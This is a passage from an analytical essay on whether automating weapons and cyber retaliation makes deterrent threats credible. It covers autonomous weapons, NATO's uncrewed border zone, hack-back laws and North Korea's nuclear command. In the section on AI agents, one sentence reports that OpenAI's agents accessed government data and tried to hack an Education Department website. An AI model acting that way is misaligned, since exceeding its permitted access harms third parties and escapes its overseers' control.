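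Weapons that nobody can recall also make it harder to stop a war. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, then loses its communication satellites. Two weeks later the countries agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received the news sinks a cruiser, and China breaks off the talks. The United States cannot assure China that showing restraint will keep it safe.

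Automation can also provide an excuse not to retaliate. If a Russian air-defence battery shot down a Turkish jet and Moscow blamed its autonomous targeting system, Leys suggests that Washington could accept the explanation to avoid a war: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb". He adds that leaders might hold the owner responsible anyway. The excuse helps after an accident, but an aggressor could also fire deliberately and blame the software.

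### Cheap threats against weak and strong opponents

Autonomous weapons might make threats credible without tying anyone's hands, simply by making them cheap to carry out. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, a paper published through GovAI, start from the standard condition for a state to mean what it threatens:

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is its chance of winning a war, *v* the value of what is in dispute and *c* the cost of fighting. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning something worth 10. If war would cost it 12, it is bluffing. If drones cut the cost to 3, it would rather fight than give up, and an opponent that knows this has reason to believe the threat.

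The political scientist Amy Zegart made a similar argument in 2018, partly from survey evidence. Drones can carry out precise strikes for a long time at low cost. Zegart argues that this low cost makes them credible, whereas states have traditionally proved their resolve through expensive gestures. Sterbenz and Trager agree, but expect states to keep making such gestures on a smaller scale.

This avoids several problems of automatic retaliation. The leader can still cancel the strike, so a false alarm need not start a war, and the adversary does not have to verify that there is no off switch. It also suits compellence better than a fixed trigger, because the owner can keep striking until the target complies, then stop.

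But it works mainly against weak opponents. If the target can bombard the threatening state's cities, *c* stays high no matter how cheap the drones are. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect autonomous weapons to change little between equals, especially nuclear powers. Sending drones to a border shows little about a government's willingness to suffer a major war. As machines take over more of the fighting, a willingness to risk soldiers' lives should become a stronger signal, so tripwire forces would still be useful.

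Cheap force has drawbacks against weak states too. A powerful state may start making threats over minor issues that were not previously worth a fight. Once mobilising takes too little sacrifice to show resolve, the state may also rely more on its reputation for following through, which gives both sides a reason not to back down. The formula applies equally to aggressors and defenders, so drones also make an aggressor's threats more believable.

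### A blockade that fires by itself

Sacks applies the commitment argument to a naval blockade made up of autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel coming within a set distance. When an adversary's crewed ships approach, the outcome depends on whether the weapons reliably follow this rule and whether the defender has made that clear.

| | The approaching side believes the weapons will follow the rule | The approaching side is unsure |
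|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are reliable** | "Tripwire deterrence": both sides know what crossing the line will do | "Single-side uncertainty": the approaching side may sail into a blockade that works |
| **The weapons are unreliable** | "Tripwire bluff": deterrence lasts until the other side learns the truth | "Brinkmanship deterrence": neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable and recommends testing such weapons in the open, even though this reveals something about how they work. His tripwire differs from Schelling's garrison because the lives at risk are those of the approaching crews. If the weapons sink a ship, the adversary's sailors die and its public may want revenge.

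Sacks also assumes that the defender leaves the weapons permanently in autonomous mode, which an open test could not prove.

His idea that switching to autonomous mode can show determination draws on a wargame. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. This is rare evidence of people using autonomy this way without a researcher telling them that it made a threat stronger. But players could also turn autonomy back down, so the setting worked more like a raised alert level than an irrevocable commitment. Outside a game, an opponent might not even be able to see the setting.

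The wargame's other findings are mixed. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, as tripwire theory predicts, but replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. That second finding is more optimistic than Leys's Korean scenario. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that someone wants to de-escalate. A single exploratory exercise can't show how often any of this would happen in a real crisis.

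### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Navies and armies have used automatic weapons for decades, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with credibility.

| System | What it can do by itself | Where people come in | Main reason for automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a close-in defence system on American warships | Find and engage incoming missiles | The crew chooses the automatic mode | Waiting for approval could cost the ship |
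| Patriot air and missile defence in automatic mode | Classify a threat and fire unless someone intervenes | Operators can override it, if they have time and doubt the software | Missiles arrive too fast for a slower decision |
| CAPTOR, an American sea mine containing a torpedo | Wait underwater for the sonar signature of an enemy ship | People decide where to lay it | It can keep watch without a crew |

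Phalanx, a ship's last defence against anti-ship missiles, is automated because warning times are short. It would work just as well if the enemy had never heard of it, and automation isn't needed to prove resolve, because no one doubts that a captain would defend the ship. The same is true of Patriot.

The CAPTOR mine is more like a commitment device. Once in place, it attacks without further human approval, and a state that announces a minefield gives its adversary a reason to stay away. But the mine commits its owner only to attacking ships that come near it, and the owner can still decide whether to fight the larger war.

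A sentry gun could do the same for a line on land. Samsung developed the SGR-A1 for the South Korean side of the border in the 2000s. It can detect and track people by itself, but the company has said it cannot fire without an operator's permission. If so, it is only semi-automatic, and a government that wanted to let an intrusion pass could tell the operator not to approve the shot.

### NATO's uncrewed zone

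NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is a plan for a belt of sensors, drones and ground robots along the alliance's borders with Russia and Belarus. General Thomas Lowin, a NATO deputy chief of staff, said the aim is to deter a Russian attack and be able to defend in a crisis, according to UNN's *Deterring Russia*.

In Manea's *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (2026), the American officer who led the concept's development explains how it should work. Sensors in the air and on the ground would detect Russian forces, cheap drones would disrupt them, and missiles and longer-range drones would destroy what was left. Rosenberg thinks Russia could threaten the region within about two years after the fighting in Ukraine ends. He expects it would try to seize territory before the alliance could agree on a response, then use nuclear threats to keep that territory.

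This is deterrence by denial. NATO would want to carry out the threat in any war it fought, so it has little need to tie its own hands. The belt also meets Reiter and Poast's main demand, that forces at the border be able to slow an attacker. They cite a 2016 RAND wargame in which Russian troops reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

Officials have not presented the machines as an automatic commitment. Lowin said the decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", according to Space War. In TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, Major Ben Schiff, who manages the initiative's data network, said people would decide what the drones do but would not fly each one, because "we don't have a million pilots".

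Brigadier General Chris Gent says in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (Ruitenberg, 2026) that NATO countries differ in how far they permit autonomous sensors to fire weapons. He wants sensors in one country to be able to trigger weapons in another. If governments permitted this in advance, the response could begin before they had all agreed to fight, which would make a quick seizure less attractive. But a faulty sensor in one country could then fire a neighbour's missiles.

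Gent describes the zone as a place where machines face the risk instead of people. Russia could therefore test it by destroying drones and sensors without killing anyone, and NATO would have to decide how much lost hardware would justify fighting. Rosenberg says the initiative supplements NATO's existing battlegroups and preserves their troops for manoeuvre, so the tripwire of soldiers would remain behind the zone.

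American plans for defending Taiwan follow similar reasoning. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, as saying he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would make an invader miserable for a month. He said this would buy time for "the rest of everything". The drones would hold off the invasion while people brought up the main force, so an attacker would still have to judge whether those people would come.

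NATO's version is at an early stage. Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, reports that the alliance is working towards an initial ability to counter drones in 2027. Rosenberg thinks the main obstacle is industrial, because planners know what to build but cannot yet buy enough of it at an affordable price or replace losses fast enough.

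## Can automatic cyber retaliation deter attacks?

Computers already respond to cyberattacks without human approval, but they nearly always block the attacker rather than retaliate. Because hackers also have good reason to doubt that a government will punish them, cyberspace seems like a natural place for an automatic commitment. However, a computer must identify the attacker before it can retaliate, unlike an automatic gun, which fires at whoever is in front of it.

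### Blocking, disruption and punishment

| Response | Example | What the defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking inside its own network | Software drops malicious traffic or isolates an infected computer | The attack fails or stops spreading |
| Disrupting the servers an attack comes from | Police break into a server abroad and delete the attacker's program | The attack stops until the attacker sets up again elsewhere |
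| Punishment beyond those servers | A military unit wipes other computers that the attacker values | Nothing directly, though the next threat may be more believable |

Only disruption and punishment are retaliation. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, similarly distinguishes defensive work on a company's own network, which is lawful, from "hack-back", acting on someone else's network.

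Blocking can deter by denial, but it doesn't need a commitment device, because nobody doubts that a bank wants to keep thieves out. A threat to disrupt an attack is also fairly believable, since disruption may stop an attack under way. The commitment argument applies mainly to punishment. Punishing a hacker recovers no stolen files and may provoke another attack, so a leader has good reason not to retaliate.

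### Why automate the response?

Japanese agencies recorded 686 billion attack-related data packets in 2024, eleven times as many as in 2015, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). That is about one attempt on each internet address every 13 seconds, too many for people to consider one by one.

Most attackers also go unpunished. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, puts the number of foreign ransomware operators successfully prosecuted in 2025 in the low double digits worldwide. Martin Libicki, a leading writer on cyber deterrence, thinks the United States clearly has the means to punish attackers, but says in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018) that the challenge is to persuade others that it can and will. A single theft is seldom worth a confrontation with Russia or China, but automatic retaliation would not depend on that comparison.

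The number and speed of attacks are reasons to automate blocking, but not punishment, which should deter about as well if it comes a month later. A government that wanted only credibility could pass a law imposing fixed penalties once investigators had named the culprit. Nye (2017) points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that a state can answer a cyberattack by means other than hacking, and lists three ways of preventing attacks besides punishment: denial, shared norms and "entanglement", or ties that make an attack hurt the attacker too.

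### Who did it?

Libicki's *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a study for the US Air Force, raises three questions that are much harder to answer for cyberattacks than for nuclear ones: whether the defender knows who attacked, whether it can threaten something the attacker values, and whether it can do so repeatedly. Automating retaliation does not resolve any of these questions.

Suppose a hacker gains 10 from an intrusion and loses 20 if punished. Unlike the invader in the deterrence game, he keeps what he took even if punished, so deterring him requires punishing more than half of his attacks. If investigators identify 40% of attackers and the government punishes one in ten of those, he faces a 4% risk. A machine that punished every identified attacker would raise the risk to 40%, which is still too low to deter him.

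Raising the penalty to 30 would deter the hacker, because his risk of punishment would then only have to exceed 33%. But if he still has an 8% chance of being punished for someone else's attack when he holds back, the threshold rises to 41% and the machine again fails to deter him.

The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* presents a game-theoretic analysis in which deterring one attacker depends on how the others behave, because every attack has several possible culprits. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who then have less fear of retaliation and attack more. The article recommends retaliating aggressively when the culprit is clear and holding back otherwise.

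A programmer could write that rule into a machine, but would have to decide what counts as clear. Loosening the standard would let fewer careful attackers go unpunished but would punish more innocent parties. Attacks are so frequent that even rare errors are a problem. At one attempt every 13 seconds, a system that retaliated against each one and blamed the wrong party once in a million times would make two or three mistakes a year for every address it protected. Most of these attempts are minor and a sensible rule would ignore them, but the system would then have to identify the serious ones.

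In 2009 the US National Academies called attribution difficult, very time-consuming and "perhaps insoluble". "Insoluble" now looks too pessimistic, because governments regularly name those they hold responsible, but they can take a long time to do so. The MirrorFace hacking campaign began around 2019. In January 2025 Japan's police said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the Chinese government was involved, as The Star's *Hit by wave of cyber attacks, Japan shifts to ‘active cyber defence’* (2025) reports.

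### Other people's computers and weapons that expire

Attackers usually work through machines they have hijacked or rented. In Japan, 99.4% of recorded attack packets came from foreign addresses, but an address identifies only the last computer on the route. Retaliation against that computer may damage a clinic or a small business whose owner never knew about the attack. It also may not hurt the attacker much, because he can move to another server.

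Demonstrating a cyber weapon can also weaken the threat. A minefield still works after its owner announces it, but a cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw in the target's software, so a demonstration would show the adversary what to patch. Even a secret weapon may stop working if the software's maker happens to fix the flaw, and using it once may make it useless the next time. A state can therefore publish its policy of retaliation but not the means, which leaves an adversary with even less to inspect than an automatic missile launcher would.

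Nobody can set the size of the penalty accurately either. In the example, a penalty of 20 was too small and one of 30 was enough, but malicious software may do nothing or spread far beyond its target. If it shuts down a hospital in retaliation for a theft of emails, the other side may see the retaliation as the real attack. Some attackers also have few computers worth hitting, a problem Libicki raised in 2009.

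Jasper, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Reading, finds that existing strategies of retaliation, denial and entanglement all lack the capability, credibility and communication needed to change attackers' behaviour. Automatic retaliation might be more credible, but its capability would be uncertain, and communicating it fully would weaken it.

### MonsterMind

The best-known proposal for automatic cyber retaliation is a programme called MonsterMind. Edward Snowden, a former contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, described it to the journalist James Bamford in 2014. It would watch internet traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign attack. Older programs could detect malicious software and stop it on arrival, but MonsterMind would "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to Bamford's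 article, as quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*.

Snowden objected that attackers can fake where an attack comes from. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also thought the programme threatened privacy, because the NSA would need access to a great deal of private traffic to spot attacks.

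The public evidence for MonsterMind is Snowden's account. Wired's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014), which accompanied the interview, called the details "scant" and said the programme was still in development. It also described retaliation more cautiously, as something the system "could" be used for. Nobody has confirmed that the NSA finished MonsterMind or switched it on, and it is unclear whether "firing back" meant disabling a server or doing wider damage.

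MonsterMind was secret until Snowden described it, so even if his account is entirely accurate, the NSA was not using the program to make a threat credible and more likely wanted to respond to attacks faster.

### American bills and programmes

American law generally forbids companies from breaking into computers they don't own, even to pursue a thief. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims disrupt an intrusion and monitor the attacker. Neither version received a floor vote, according to The Cipher Brief.

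The Trump administration is more willing to involve companies. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released in March 2026, promises to "create real risk for adversaries" and to give companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a response whose author doubts that putting offence first will do much about capable states such as China.

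In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a bill named after letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers (Office of Congressman Tim Burchett, *Congressman Burchett Introduces Bill to Allow to President to Issue Cyber Letters*, 2026). The bill would let the president license private firms to disrupt the systems of listed foreign hackers and seize their assets abroad (U.S. Senate, *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, 2026). The government could pay bounties from the money the firms recovered.

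These bounties would be a commitment device of sorts even without automation, because a firm that earns money by striking back has a reason to do so even when a president would rather not. But the firm would also have a reason to pursue the hackers with the most cryptocurrency instead of those who did the most harm. And a president who wanted to avoid a crisis could presumably withdraw the firm's licence.

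The programme that President Trump ordered in August is more restrictive. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups under government supervision. Companies must stop if an operation goes beyond what officials approved, and may have to post a bond of at least $1 million. Officials will treat a foreign group as independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This makes it easier to act when attribution is incomplete, but raises the risk of hitting a foreign intelligence service by mistake.

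The order tells companies to warn the government if they believe that an operation may kill someone or amount to an armed attack. The law firm Cooley, in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), takes this as a sign of how badly such operations could go wrong. It adds that a hosting provider might not know about an operation running through its systems until something broke, and that American approval would not protect a company from prosecution abroad. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that in mid-October the government was still preparing the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

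### Japan's active cyber defence

Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets the police and the armed forces enter servers used for an attack and neutralise them, if possible before the attack does any damage. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) explains that specially appointed police officers may act when a serious attack seems imminent, but must consult the foreign minister first if the server is abroad. The armed forces may act only if the prime minister designates the attack as serious enough. An independent commission approves each action beforehand, except in emergencies, when officers may notify it afterwards.

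Japan began active cyberdefense operations on 1 October 2026. These may include deleting harmful programs from attackers' servers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). A senior official told the broadcaster TV Asahi that the new power was comparable to being able to strike enemy bases.

The law aims at prevention. The strategy the cabinet adopted in December 2025 goes further and calls for "government-centered defense and deterrence", as *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* reports. IDSA's *Japan Digest December 2025* (2025) adds that Japan wants to "continuously impose costs" on attackers, even when they are not attacking a protected system. China noticed and said it was "gravely concerned", according to its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks* (2025).

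Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Straits Times that attackers might fear retaliation a little, but not enough. Recorded Future expects them to switch to targeting foreign subsidiaries and small suppliers without attacking less overall. By early November a wave of data breaches had hit dozens of Japanese companies and agencies, and the government announced a 10 billion yen emergency package, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). Five weeks is too short to test deterrence. The government's new powers to collect communications data, which should help it find attackers, also don't take effect until November 2027.

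| Measure | Must a person approve the action? | Is deterrence a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act (bills of 2017 and 2019) | The victim company decides | Yes, as one expected benefit |
| American cyber strategy (March 2026) | The strategy does not specify | Partly. It promises to raise attackers' costs, but uses the word "deter" only for AI that protects federal networks |
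| Letters of marque bill (July 2026) | The president chooses the firms and targets, but need not approve each operation | Yes |
| American programme for companies (August 2026) | Yes, in writing before every operation | No, the aim is to fight crime |
| Japan's law (2025) | Yes, usually with the commission's approval beforehand | Not in the law, but in the later strategy |

None of these measures expressly lets software decide to retaliate. The August order encourages automation to streamline the American programme but still requires the written approvals.

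### Do AI agents change the balance?

The March strategy calls for "agentic AI", meaning software that plans and carries out tasks by itself, to expand network defence and disruption. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued in November that AI-generated attacks make a rapid response essential. Agents strengthen the case for automatic blocking, because defenders have less time and face more attacks. Agents may also let a government disrupt more servers at once than its staff could.

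Autonomous agents help less with punishment. An agent could sift technical evidence faster than a human investigator, but an attacker's agent could also plant false evidence faster, and it is unclear which side would gain more. An attacker could also hope to confuse an agent that weighs the evidence afresh each time, or persuade it not to retaliate. If both sides let such agents retaliate, a forged attack could set off several rounds of reprisals before anyone had checked whether the first was justified.

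Agents can also cause incidents that nobody ordered. In September 2026 Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. A threat of retaliation can encourage a company to control its agents better, but it can't deter an attack that no person chose to make. If the agents had broken into a foreign ministry, a system built to punish the apparent attacker might have retaliated against the United States.

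## Do states seek credibility by giving up human control?

A state that automates its weapons to make a threat credible would be expected to behave differently from one that fears a first strike or needs to react quickly. It would announce the system, because a secret commitment can't convince an adversary, and it would make the response hard to cancel. The need to survive a first strike or react quickly would also not be enough to explain why it wanted the system.

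If a state keeps its automatic system secret, that is close to conclusive evidence that it did not build the system for credibility. Having another motive is weaker evidence, because a state's claim to have an automatic system is easier to believe if the state also fears a strike that would kill its leaders. A state that wanted credibility might therefore prefer a system with a second use, and a test that treats other motives as evidence against the credibility motive would wrongly count this against it.

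| Case | Announced? | Hard to cancel? | Sufficient reason in survival or speed? | Likeliest motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pre-delegation under Eisenhower | No | No, officers used their judgment | Yes | Survival and speed |
| Perimeter | Not in Soviet times | No, officers decide | Yes | Survival |
| Soviet proposal for a crisis switch (1985) | It would have been | Unclear | Partly | Partly credibility, but leaders did not adopt it |
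| American "dead hand", 2024 version | It would have been | No, the switch had no lock | Yes | Speed, with credibility added |
| Pakistan's nuclear posture | Yes, apart from the details | Partly, once weapons are in the field | Partly | Credibility, through people |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Yes | No | Yes | Survival, with some credibility |
| Phalanx and Patriot | Yes | No | Yes | Speed |
| An announced field of CAPTOR mines | Yes | Partly | Partly, since mines need no crew | Denial |
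| NATO's uncrewed zone | Yes | No, people control lethal force | Yes | Denial |
| MonsterMind, as Snowden described it | No | Unknown | Yes | Speed |

No automatic system that a state is known to have deployed meets all three conditions. The 1985 Soviet proposal comes closest. Horowitz (2026) notes conflicting accounts of Perimeter, which make the system a doubtful example of automation but hardly affect the conclusion about Soviet motives. If experts still disagree about the system after forty years, the Soviet Union can't have been using it as a clear public commitment.

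### North Korea's law and its constitution

North Korea has come closer than any other state to announcing automatic nuclear retaliation. Under a law it passed in September 2022, if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance" (quoted in Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). Davenport reads this as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike by showing that such a strike would not neutralise the arsenal. South Korea and the United States had rehearsed decapitation strikes in joint exercises.

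In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had gone further. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, citing The Telegraph, presented the sentence about an automatic strike as a new constitutional provision. But it is the same sentence as in the 2022 law, apart from small differences in translation. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* told much the same story but attributed the sentence to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law rather than to the constitution.

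The amended constitution that North Korea posted in November on its official web portal, Naenara, does not require automatic nuclear launch. Under Article 89, Kim Jong Un commands the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top policy-making body, and may delegate authority over their use to a state nuclear command body. The Russian state news agency Sputnik read the published text and also reported this power to delegate.

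The text North Korea posted matches the version South Korea had obtained and released in May, according to a South Korean newspaper cited by Cole (2026) in *North Korea drops new constitution*. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, also found that the posted text confirmed the changes reported earlier. The English translation of the May version in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* has no automatic-strike clause either. The translation leaves out two articles and summarises five, but all seven are in the part on the parliament.

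The constitution now lets Kim delegate the decision but doesn't require him to, so the reports had the change backwards. It doesn't repeal the 2022 law, though, and that law's sentence about an automatic strike may well still be in force.

The North Korean parliament adopted Article 89 on 23 March 2026, a few weeks after American and Israeli attacks killed much of Iran's leadership. The historian Andrei Lankov told reporters in May that Iran had been "the wake-up call" because of those killings. The attacks can't explain a sentence written more than three years earlier, but they might help to explain Article 89. However, 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), from an American website that specialises in North Korea, says it is highly probable that Article 89 only made public, in broad terms, plans that had existed for years.

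### Why "automatic" probably means people

The 2022 law also provides for a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions on nuclear weapons. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* takes this as a sign that people remain in the loop. It describes five ways Kim could arrange for his weapons to be used if he were dead or cut off.

| Model | What Kim does beforehand | Who decides if he is cut off |
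|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Prepares an order with fixed targets | Nobody, because officers just carry out the order |
| Devolution | Names a line of successors | The successor |
| Delegation | Orders the strike himself and leaves the details to officers | Officers, but only if he gave the order in time |
| Pre-delegation | Gives commanders authority that takes effect if they lose contact with him | The commanders |
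| Hybrid | Gives such authority only to certain units, probably those with short-range weapons | Commanders of those units |

In 2022, 38 North thought the law came closest to the first model. On that reading, "automatic" would describe how officers must behave, as in Norway's 1949 directive, which told officers to mobilise regardless of what the government appeared to order. The plan records a decision Kim has already made, and no surviving leader is supposed to review it.

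Before opening the envelope, the officers would still have to judge whether an attack had put the command system "in danger", which no sensor can measure. That trigger condition could cover a missile that misses Kim's bunker, an air strike on a radio station or perhaps a cyberattack. Because the order depends on the officers' judgment, it is close to pre-delegation in practice.

Article 89 moves North Korea's published rules further in that direction, since it concerns authority and not just an order. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command, but the 2026 article from 38 North says the 2022 law already provided for delegation. The institute seems to be right about the wording, since 38 North's earlier analysis found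 nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor.

North Korea could still have a hidden computer, but a hidden one would do nothing for credibility.

### How believable does the threat have to be?

North Korea's problem is partly credibility. If Kim dies, the people who inherit his weapons might not retaliate because they want to stay alive. 38 North raises this possibility for a named successor, and it also applies to officers with a prepared order. By saying it would retaliate "automatically", North Korea warns attackers not to count on their hesitation.

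The deterrence game's 9.1% threshold, calculated for a prize of 10 and a loss of 100 in a war, assumes that the attacker would remain at peace if it did not attack. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for pre-emptive strikes when a North Korean nuclear attack seems imminent, and deterrence is much harder in that situation.

Suppose South Korea's leaders think there is a 40% chance that Kim will attack with nuclear weapons if they wait. Waiting has an expected loss of 40. If *r* is the chance of nuclear retaliation for killing him, striking first has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r*. Striking is better when *r* is below 50/110, or about 45%, so to deter the strike North Korea needs a chance of retaliation about five times as high as in peacetime.

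Relying on officers might not make retaliation likely enough to deter an attack. If there were a 70% chance that the order reached the officers, an 80% chance that they obeyed it, and a 70% chance that the launch succeeded after the attack, the chance of retaliation would be 39%. A machine that always obeyed would raise this to 49%, just enough to deter. This is one of the few situations in which replacing people with machines could make a real difference to deterrence. But keeping the officers and raising the chance that the order arrives to 90% would do slightly better, at 50%, and would not require Kim to give up any control.

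Automation can also make a South Korean first strike harder to deter. If South Korea thinks the system might fire by mistake, it has another reason to expect a nuclear attack while it waits, and so another reason to strike first. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, a commentary from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, argues that the law greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. It adds that the safety and security of North Korea's command system are likely to be poor.

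The 2022 law clearly meets the first condition of the motive test, since state media published it and Kim gave a speech about it. The evidence for Article 89 is weaker. The government took its constitution offline in March 2024 and did not post the new one until November 2026, more than seven months after adopting it. A government mainly trying to convince its enemies that officers could fire without Kim would have had little reason to wait, or to let South Korea publish the news first.

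The threat does not meet the second condition. Davenport notes that North Korea's largely symbolic legislature is unlikely to block Kim if he wants to change nuclear policy. The new constitution also gives him a veto over laws. Nothing in either text prevents him from cancelling the plan during a crisis while he is alive.

It also fails the third condition, because fear of decapitation is enough to explain both the prepared order and the delegation. The Institute for the Study of War thinks North Korea may want both a more believable threat of retaliation and a command system that still works when dispersed forces lose contact with the capital. This seems the best reading, since a state can give its officers orders to help it survive and then publicize having done so to make its threats more credible.

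### A secret delegation and a public one

The United States and Pakistan have used pre-delegation differently. President Eisenhower approved a basic authorisation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior American commanders had instructions that let them use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach the president in time. The government kept the pre-delegation secret, and the public learned of it only decades later, from documents that the National Security Archive obtained and published.

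This arrangement covered cases where the president was dead or unreachable, or where an attack came too fast to consult him. It was secret, so credibility can't have been the motive. During the 1964 election campaign, Barry Goldwater argued openly for giving NATO's commander some authority over battlefield nuclear weapons. President Johnson's side, by then more concerned with voters than with Moscow, attacked him for it without disclosing that commanders already had such authority.

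In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang calls Pakistan's nuclear posture "asymmetric escalation". Pakistan has a weaker army than India and threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and quickly, against a major conventional attack. Since India could doubt that Pakistan would start a nuclear war, Pakistan has to make its weapons look usable. It is fairly open about what weapons it has and when it might use them, and Narang argues that for this posture Pakistan must be able to move weapons to the front and release them to officers there.

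If Pakistan gives field officers control of nuclear weapons, an order not to fire may not reach them in time, and an officer about to be overrun might fire even if the government would rather negotiate. India has to take that chance into account. Giving officers control also raises the danger of unauthorised use or theft. Pakistani officials insist that control remains centralised, but outsiders don't know how much authority officers would actually get in a war, or when.

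Among the postures in the table that states have adopted, Pakistan's best fits the credibility motive. It relies on people, so India has no code to inspect, and the Pakistani government gives up very little control until the weapons leave their bases.

### Why leaders hold back

Reiter emphasises the fear of being dragged into the wrong war, but personal rule gives dictators another reason to keep decisions in their own hands. 38 North notes that Kim has replaced his senior military leaders exceptionally often, which suggests that he does not trust them. It also notes that naming a successor could create a rival. Giving commanders launch authority would imply that someone else is fit to make the decision.

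Kim might instead prefer a computer if he distrusted his officers, but he would then depend on whoever maintained it. A computer that nobody could stop would also be out of his control.

Governments have also said publicly that they will keep people in charge. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's 2024 agreement with the United States covered only the decision to use the weapons, not the information behind it. Russia did not join either commitment.

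A government gives up little by making these pledges, and nobody can check whether it will keep them, so they are weak evidence of what it would do in a desperate crisis. They are better evidence that it does not want to make such threats now. A government that planned to rely on an automatic threat would undermine that threat by promising never to build the system.

Russia's absence is harder to interpret. It may want to keep the option of giving up human control, or it may dislike discussing its command system. Staying silent also gives it some of the benefit of an automatic system without building one, since its adversaries cannot entirely rule out that it has one.

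The lack of any announced system is stronger evidence than the pledges are that states don't seek credibility by giving up human control. Militaries keep weapons secret, so it is usually risky to assume that a weapon nobody has seen doesn't exist. But a state that builds a machine to convince an adversary has to let the adversary know about it.

### When the temptation might be stronger

Wargames show that people under pressure sometimes turn to automation. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a nuclear crisis game with 580 participants, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some players learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack. This encouraged some of them to pre-delegate or automate launch authority, but it did not push them to use nuclear weapons at once.

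The players feared losing the ability to respond, so the result supports the survival motive. They gave up no real control and faced no real generals. Still, the game suggests that leaders who usually want to keep control can quickly become willing to give it up when they think they would otherwise have none. RAND's earlier game, in which players changed autonomy settings to signal resolve, is closer to the credibility motive.

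North Korea has high stakes and a leader who seems to distrust his military, two of the conditions that Schwartz and Horowitz name for a believable automated threat. But it probably lacks the sensors and command system needed to make automation safe enough even for a reckless leader.

North Korea's ability to retaliate is also improving. Han (2026) estimates in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that the country has 60 to 100 weapons and enough new material each year for perhaps 7 to 18 more. He thinks recent exercises show advanced skill in authenticating orders and handling the weapons. As more weapons can survive an attack and more orders can get through, Kim has less need for a system that launches automatically.

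Schwartz and Horowitz think an automated threat could be more believable when a government is losing a war and may not survive defeat. There is little historical evidence about this situation, because no nuclear-armed government has yet faced a conventional defeat that threatened its existence. Soviet leaders turned down an automatic mode in 1985, and American officials rejected the idea in 2019, both in peacetime. Their caution is good evidence of how states plan in ordinary times, but a government close to collapse might decide differently, and might not have time to build a very reliable system.

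### Would a binding ban help?

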